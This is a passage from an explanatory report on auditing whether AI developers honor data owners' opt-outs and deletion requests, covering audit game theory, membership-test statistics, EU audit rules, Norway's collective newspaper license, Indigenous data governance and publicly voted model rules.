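Lin and colleagues also consider what happens if the auditor announces the number of tests in advance. The operator then takes that number into account, so the auditor can use it to influence the operator's behavior. Announcing the number always gives the auditor a higher payoff than keeping it secret. In the simulations, it raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the operator's by up to 41%.

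But the auditor's measure counts income from fines as a benefit. If that income has enough weight relative to thorough unlearning, the auditor does best by announcing fewer tests than it would otherwise run, letting the operator unlearn less thoroughly, and collecting more in fines, after costs, which would leave data owners worse off. The argument for announcing audits is therefore strongest for a regulator that cares mainly about deletion and doesn't depend on fines for its budget.

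An auditor can also announce how many tests it will run without revealing what they are. For example, if a newspaper has hidden canaries in its articles, the auditor can publish its testing schedule and keep the canaries secret.

### Whether the game applies to language models

The experiments used a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 images. The formula for the operator's loss assumes a bowl-shaped prediction error, which large language models don't have. The developer of a large language model also can't pick a value of $\varepsilon$, because no practical method offers a useful certified guarantee at that scale. A regulator therefore can't use the 3.7% turning point to decide when to test such a model less.

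The game also overstates how often an auditor would catch the operator. Certified unlearning puts two limits on how often any test can succeed, and Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor reaches the looser one. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, their formula gives each test a 63% chance of catching the operator, whereas the stricter limit is 2.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

The main analysis also treats false alarms as negligible, even though an operator fails the audit if it fails any single test. If each of seven independent tests had a 5% false positive rate, an operator that had unlearned perfectly would have about a 30% chance of being fined. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, real tests on the same model also tend to produce the same errors, so repeating them may add little. For example, rerunning one of the output-based verifiers that Zhou and colleagues fooled would probably not have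 helped much.

A developer has little reason to pay for thorough unlearning if nobody is likely to check, and a believable promise to check can change its behavior before any test takes place. A regulator could make that promise today about training records, which can be checked more reliably than unlearning.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Developers object to outside audits partly because of the work involved. Achille and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, argue that modern training datasets are too large to inspect each item by hand. But an auditor can search for one newspaper's articles without reading the rest of the dataset, and can check a sample of a training run instead of repeating all of it. The EU regulation also limits access to what is appropriate for the evaluation's purpose.

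Developers can reasonably worry about secrecy when an auditor might work for a competitor. Before appointing an outside expert, the European Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with AI developers, or has had contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the developer can object to a particular expert. The inspections of OpenAI's data show that even opponents in a lawsuit can examine training data without making it public.

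One objection to giving auditors access to a model's weights is that each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The Commission therefore has to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. Its power to switch off the developer's logs is harder to defend on security grounds, because those logs could also help the developer notice a theft. To address this, the auditor could keep its own sealed log, which investigators could open if the weights leaked.

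## Conflicting claims among many stakeholders

The developer of a model trained on much of the web is accountable to thousands of data owners, as well as to the model's users and the public. Honoring one party's preference can mean overriding another's.

### When a platform decides for its users

Whoever controls a website's signals often decides for people who were never asked, such as a forum's members. Lawenda calls a refusal that a platform sets for its customers *delegated consent*. Platform defaults produced most of the refusals in two of the five countries he studied.

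Authors and platforms can also want opposite things. In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some members protested by deleting or defacing their own answers. Moderators restored the answers, which other programmers still relied on, and suspended some of the protesters' accounts.

Lawenda describes three ways a platform could handle the choice. It could refuse by default and tell site owners how to change the setting, ask each new customer to decide, or set nothing. He expects the first to protect the most sites and the second to best reflect an informed choice. The third leaves the decision to owners, most of whom never make it. None of these gives a choice to people who post on someone else's site, who would need a setting in their own accounts. Until they have one, an auditor who checks a developer against robots.txt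 can show only that the developer obeyed the site's operator.

### One text, several signals

Suppose ten newspapers print the same news agency story, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing AI training. If a developer checks each web address separately, it can use the story as long as at least one newspaper allows training, which has a probability of $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or about 99.4%. If any refusal excludes the story, the developer can use it only if all ten allow training, which has a probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%. The rule for combining signals therefore affects whether the developer can use the story more than any one newspaper's decision does.

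Neither rule is satisfactory. The first lets one permissive copy override nine refusals. The second would let a spam site keep an encyclopedia out of training by copying it and blocking crawlers. EU law suggests a third rule, because it gives the power to refuse to the rightholder, here probably the agency. To apply it, a developer would have to know who holds the rights to each text, and web addresses don't show that.

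### One record, several people

A single record can also describe people who disagree about what should happen to it. Suppose a tenant writes a forum post about an unsafe apartment and names her landlord. She later wants her old address removed but the warning kept, while the landlord wants the whole post deleted. Under the GDPR, each can ask to have data about themselves erased, but the exception for freedom of expression may protect her criticism of him.

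The developer could delete only the address from its files. That makes her request harder to verify in a trained model, because the forget set is one line and the rest of the post belongs in the retain set. A membership test on the whole post could correctly show that the model had learned the post even if the developer had removed every trace of the address, so the auditor would have to test for the address itself.

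### When a refusal makes the model worse for others

The people who use a model may also lose something when data owners refuse to let their work be used for training. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, tested this in Norwegian, a smaller language. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on about 40 billion words and the other on about 82 billion words that included books and newspapers controlled by publishers. The second model scored 6.73% higher on average across a set of mostly Norwegian tasks. Its data also contained more text in other languages, so the protected works may not explain the whole difference.

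The kind of text mattered too. Further training on newspapers raised the first model's average score by 6.37%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40% but made the model's writing more varied. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the protected works made very little difference. Mistral might already have been trained on similar text, but the researchers couldn't check because its developer hadn't disclosed the training data.

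After seeing the results, some rightholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that covered their newspapers. The researchers removed about 1 billion words from the smaller collection and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. A few owners can therefore sometimes withdraw without making the models much worse, even if losing all publishers would do serious damage.

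In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), models with 1.5 billion weights lost almost no general knowledge when their developers honored web opt-outs, but excluding major publishers made them worse at biomedical tasks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that opt-outs removed more tokens from Apertus's English data than from its multilingual data, where the losses fell mainly on widely used European languages. But losing one good news site could do more harm in a language that has only a few than losing thousands does in English.

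Refusals can also lower the average quality of the data that remains available for training. Lawenda cites a 2026 study in which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined news sites with a robots.txt file. Among these, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

Evidence on removal after training is more mixed. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines how an image classifier that forgets one demographic group can shift its predictions onto related groups whose data was kept. But *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found no significant loss of performance when all the deleted data came from a single group, whether privileged or unprivileged. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) tested its own method on tables of criminal, income and school records. Raising the amount unlearned from minority groups from 5%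 to 20% changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group. If 2% of users belong to a minority and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 60% while staying the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. An auditor would need separate results for each group to detect the harm.

People in such groups may also ask for deletion more often. Bourtoule and colleagues, who introduced the SISA method of splitting a model into submodels, suggest that people may want their data erased if a model is biased against them. They propose concentrating the data of likely requesters in a few submodels to reduce retraining. To do that, a developer would have to sort people by how likely they are to request deletion, possibly using the same sensitive characteristics that led to the bias.

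### Why large owners can prove more

Suppose training on an item shifts its membership score by an average of $d$ standard deviations. If an owner tests $n$ items, the expected z-score, which measures how far the result is from what chance would produce, is

$$z = d\sqrt{n}$$

The table assumes a shift of 0.05 and a 5% false positive rate.

| Items tested | Expected z-score | Chance of detecting training |
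|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 7% |
| 87 | 0.47 | 12% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 5 | More than 99.9% |

For an owner with ten items, the chance of a correct detection is barely higher than the chance of a false alarm. The assumed shift is realistic for an outsider. With normally distributed scores, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.514, close to the 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues measured for a plain loss test without a comparison model.

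The formula assumes that the items are independent, that their scores vary equally, and that the owner knows exactly how untrained items would score. If the owner estimates the untrained scores from a comparison group of the same size, the z-score for 10,000 items falls to 3.5. Independence matters even more. If the scores of any two items had a correlation of 0.01, for example because they are articles that share a house style, 10,000 items would carry as much information as 99 independent ones, and the z-score would be 0.5.

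As in the OLMo 2 experiment, a larger collection doesn't correct for a bad comparison group. If the comparison texts differ from the owner's by 0.05 standard deviations for a reason unrelated to training, such as topic, 10,000 articles will produce a z-score of 5 even if the model never trained on them. The owner would then confidently make a false accusation, whereas an owner with few articles and the same flawed comparison would probably get an inconclusive result. Owners with few documents have a better chance of detecting their use in post-training, because *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that individual post-training documents left stronger signals than pretraining documents.

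Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, studied the same inequality in fine-tuning. They tested whether a model had learned from a particular contributor, using other samples of that contributor's writing. In a simplified setting, the average test score has an upper limit of

$$\alpha \, \chi^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the contributor's share of the data and $\chi^2$ measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. In one of the datasets, half of 2,839 news sites had 87 articles or fewer, while the largest had 24,480. If their writing were equally distinctive, the largest site's limit would be about 281 times that of a site with 87 articles.

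Small owners can partly compensate if their data is distinctive. When Kandpal and colleagues gave artificial contributors a recognizable shared feature, similar to an email signature, the test's AUC rose by up to 40%. They also found that limiting each contributor's share of the data could protect privacy, at least when there are many contributors. However, this limit would also weaken a data owner's evidence.

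### How checking one claim exposes other people

Evidence about one owner's data can also contain other people's data. Newspapers suing OpenAI asked for a sample of 120 million user conversations to learn how often ChatGPT had reproduced their journalism. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated the sample down to 20 million conversations, then removed so much from it that the court reportedly called it unusable. The users, who may have discussed their health or marriages with the chatbot, were not parties to the case.

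In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to penalize OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused the company of deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. Сизов reports that they alleged OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymized conversations to study copying from other authors. If so, a neutral expert could perhaps have run the company's search and given the newspapers only the matching passages and a count.

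Like a searchable dataset, a membership test can reveal secrets to outsiders. Kandpal and colleagues' method needs only a few samples of a person's writing and the probabilities the model assigns to them. An employer with some of an employee's emails could use it to learn that a developer had fine-tuned a model on the employee's messages to a support group.

Cryptographic records can also leak information. A developer who proves that a document is missing from a hash tree reveals the neighboring hashes, which belong to other people's documents. If one of those documents is a standard letter, someone could identify it by guessing the name and address, unless the developer used a zero-knowledge proof to hide the hashes.

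Proof of deletion can disclose what the owner wanted to hide. Tiwary and colleagues point out that a successful deletion request is evidence that the data was in the model and that its owner asked for removal. This hardly matters for the newspaper, which has announced its refusal publicly, but it matters much more to someone whose forum post mentions an illness.

Processing many requests together doesn't necessarily hide them from someone who has both the earlier and later models. It would be safer for a confidential auditor to examine both models and tell each person only whether their own request passed.

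### Collective licenses

If owners can't prove much alone, an organization can bargain for all of them. Norway's government asked its National Library to build language models for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, and for the Sámi languages. The first models trained on protected newspaper text, in Bokmål and Nynorsk, came out in August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*.

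The state pays newspapers 45 million kroner a year for two years under an agreement signed by Kopinor, a collecting society that licenses works on behalf of many rightholders. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that publishers keep half and the other half goes to the writers, including freelancers. The writers at each newspaper split their share equally. Many will receive 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, and some at small newspapers up to 10,000.

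Under the agreement, nobody has to measure how much a particular article influenced the model. The head of the journalists' union told Greger that more individualized payments would have required dedicated staff and cost millions of kroner. But this simpler scheme pays a reporter who wrote 500 articles the same as a colleague who wrote five. It also leaves out trade and niche publications, and photographers get nothing because the models learn only from text.

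The agreement provides for payment and also restricts use. The library can train only on articles published through 2024, and nobody may use the models to compete with the newspapers unless the newspapers supply content to the service. An auditor could check the first condition against the library's training records, but checking the second would require monitoring what companies build with the models.

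A collective agreement also depends on someone paying for it. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an opinion piece written with publishers and authors, Kopinor complains that the government's 2027 budget proposal contains no money for a finished agreement on books. Kopinor has an interest in the deal, but its claim that books would improve the models has some support. De la Rosa and colleagues found that nonfiction helped, though fiction on its own did not.

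Collecting societies can also claim too much. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) questions whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when they license uses that copyright exceptions already allow without permission. Creative Commons prefers a levy that would support a general fund for open information, without giving each rightholder a right to payment. The fund might help projects such as volunteer-written encyclopedias, which a society of professional authors would not normally represent, but it would not pay the newspaper for its articles.

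### Trusts, cooperatives and pooled audits

In a *data trust*, trustees manage data under a legal duty to the people they represent. In a *data cooperative*, the members own the organization and vote on its rules. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, lets each member decide which research projects may use their records. This works because the cooperative can withhold a record before a project starts, but withholding a record doesn't remove what a language model has already learned from it.

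Such an organization could also test models for its members. If 250 owners pooled ten articles each, they would have an 80% chance of detecting training on the combined 2,500 articles, under the earlier assumptions. They could also share one canary, which would appear far more often than if only one owner used it.

A pooled result applies to the group, though. If the developer left out one member's ten articles and used the other 2,490, the expected z-score would fall only from 2.50 to 2.49, too little for that member to tell whether the developer had honored her refusal. If the developer used only half of the articles, the expected z-score would fall to 1.25, and the group would probably miss the violation. Pooled tests are therefore more useful for negotiating a shared license than for checking that a developer left out one person's work.

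### Indigenous data governance

Indigenous communities often have an interest in data that no individual member owns. A museum may hold the copyright to old recordings of a community's songs, and a broadcaster may control the website where they appear. The community then has no legally recognized way to signal its preferences, even if its members consider some songs unsuitable for outsiders.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address such cases. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a developer should ask whether the community has authority over the recordings and will benefit from their use, as well as whether they are legally available.

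Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers, built its own speech recognition tools, and uses a license based on guardianship that requires projects to benefit Māori people. Keeping both the recordings and the tools gives the community more influence than an opt-out would.

A condition like this is hard to audit because training records can show whether a developer used the recordings, but not whether the finished product helped the people who made them. A community could instead train a removable module like those in FlexOlmo, and withdraw it from the host's model if the benefits never came. Other speakers of the language might then lose the tool too, so the community would still need a fair way to decide who represents it.

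### Models guided by many people's preferences

Some developers have asked the public how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organizers kept statements that had support across different opinion groups and used them to train a model. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules in tests covering nine social categories, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

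A developer can honor one newspaper's refusal to share data by leaving out its articles, and still use a rival's. But it can't always honor everyone's vote on how a model should behave. If 600 people want a chatbot to give frank medical advice and 400 want it to send everyone to a doctor, one default can't satisfy them all. If the developer sides with the majority, the 400 can reasonably ask whether it counted their votes, but they can't reasonably ask for proof that the model follows their preference.

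The developer could prove that it counted the votes by publishing a commitment to the list of anonymous ballots, giving each participant a proof that their ballot is included, and letting anyone recount the total. Showing that the resulting rules changed the model is harder. One vote among 1,000 changes a statement's support by 0.1 percentage points, and no test of the model's answers could detect an effect that small. Auditors can test whether the model generally follows the adopted rules, but participants have to rely on the published procedure to connect their votes to those rules.

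*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions the goal of combining everyone's preferences. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A general assistant might then be obliged not to reprint a newspaper's articles, even if most users would like to read them for free.

### Fair procedures without proof for each person

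Health insurers face a similar difficulty when they can't pay for every treatment. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin argued that patients can have good reason to accept a refusal as legitimate if the insurer publishes its reasons, bases its decisions on considerations that fair-minded people would find relevant, and allows appeals. They added that someone must enforce these conditions.

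A developer could do the same by publishing and explaining its rule for conflicting signals and giving the newspaper a way to appeal. Outside auditors could then check a random sample of cases. If they examined 300 of 100,000 refusals and found that the developer had honored all 300, they could say with 95% confidence that it had ignored fewer than about 1% of the total. Most owners would never receive proof that their own refusal was honored, but they would know that the procedure usually worked.

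A check of overall compliance may miss failures that affect a small group. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 refusals came from Sámi-language websites, and the developer's software missed all 500 because it couldn't process the language, but handled the rest correctly. The overall failure rate would be 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 refusals would have a 22% chance of including none from those sites. An auditor who also sampled each language separately would find the problem immediately.

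A fair procedure cannot replace an individual's legal right. If a chatbot prints someone's home address after the developer has agreed to delete it, that person needs the developer to fix their case, however well it handled everyone else's requests.
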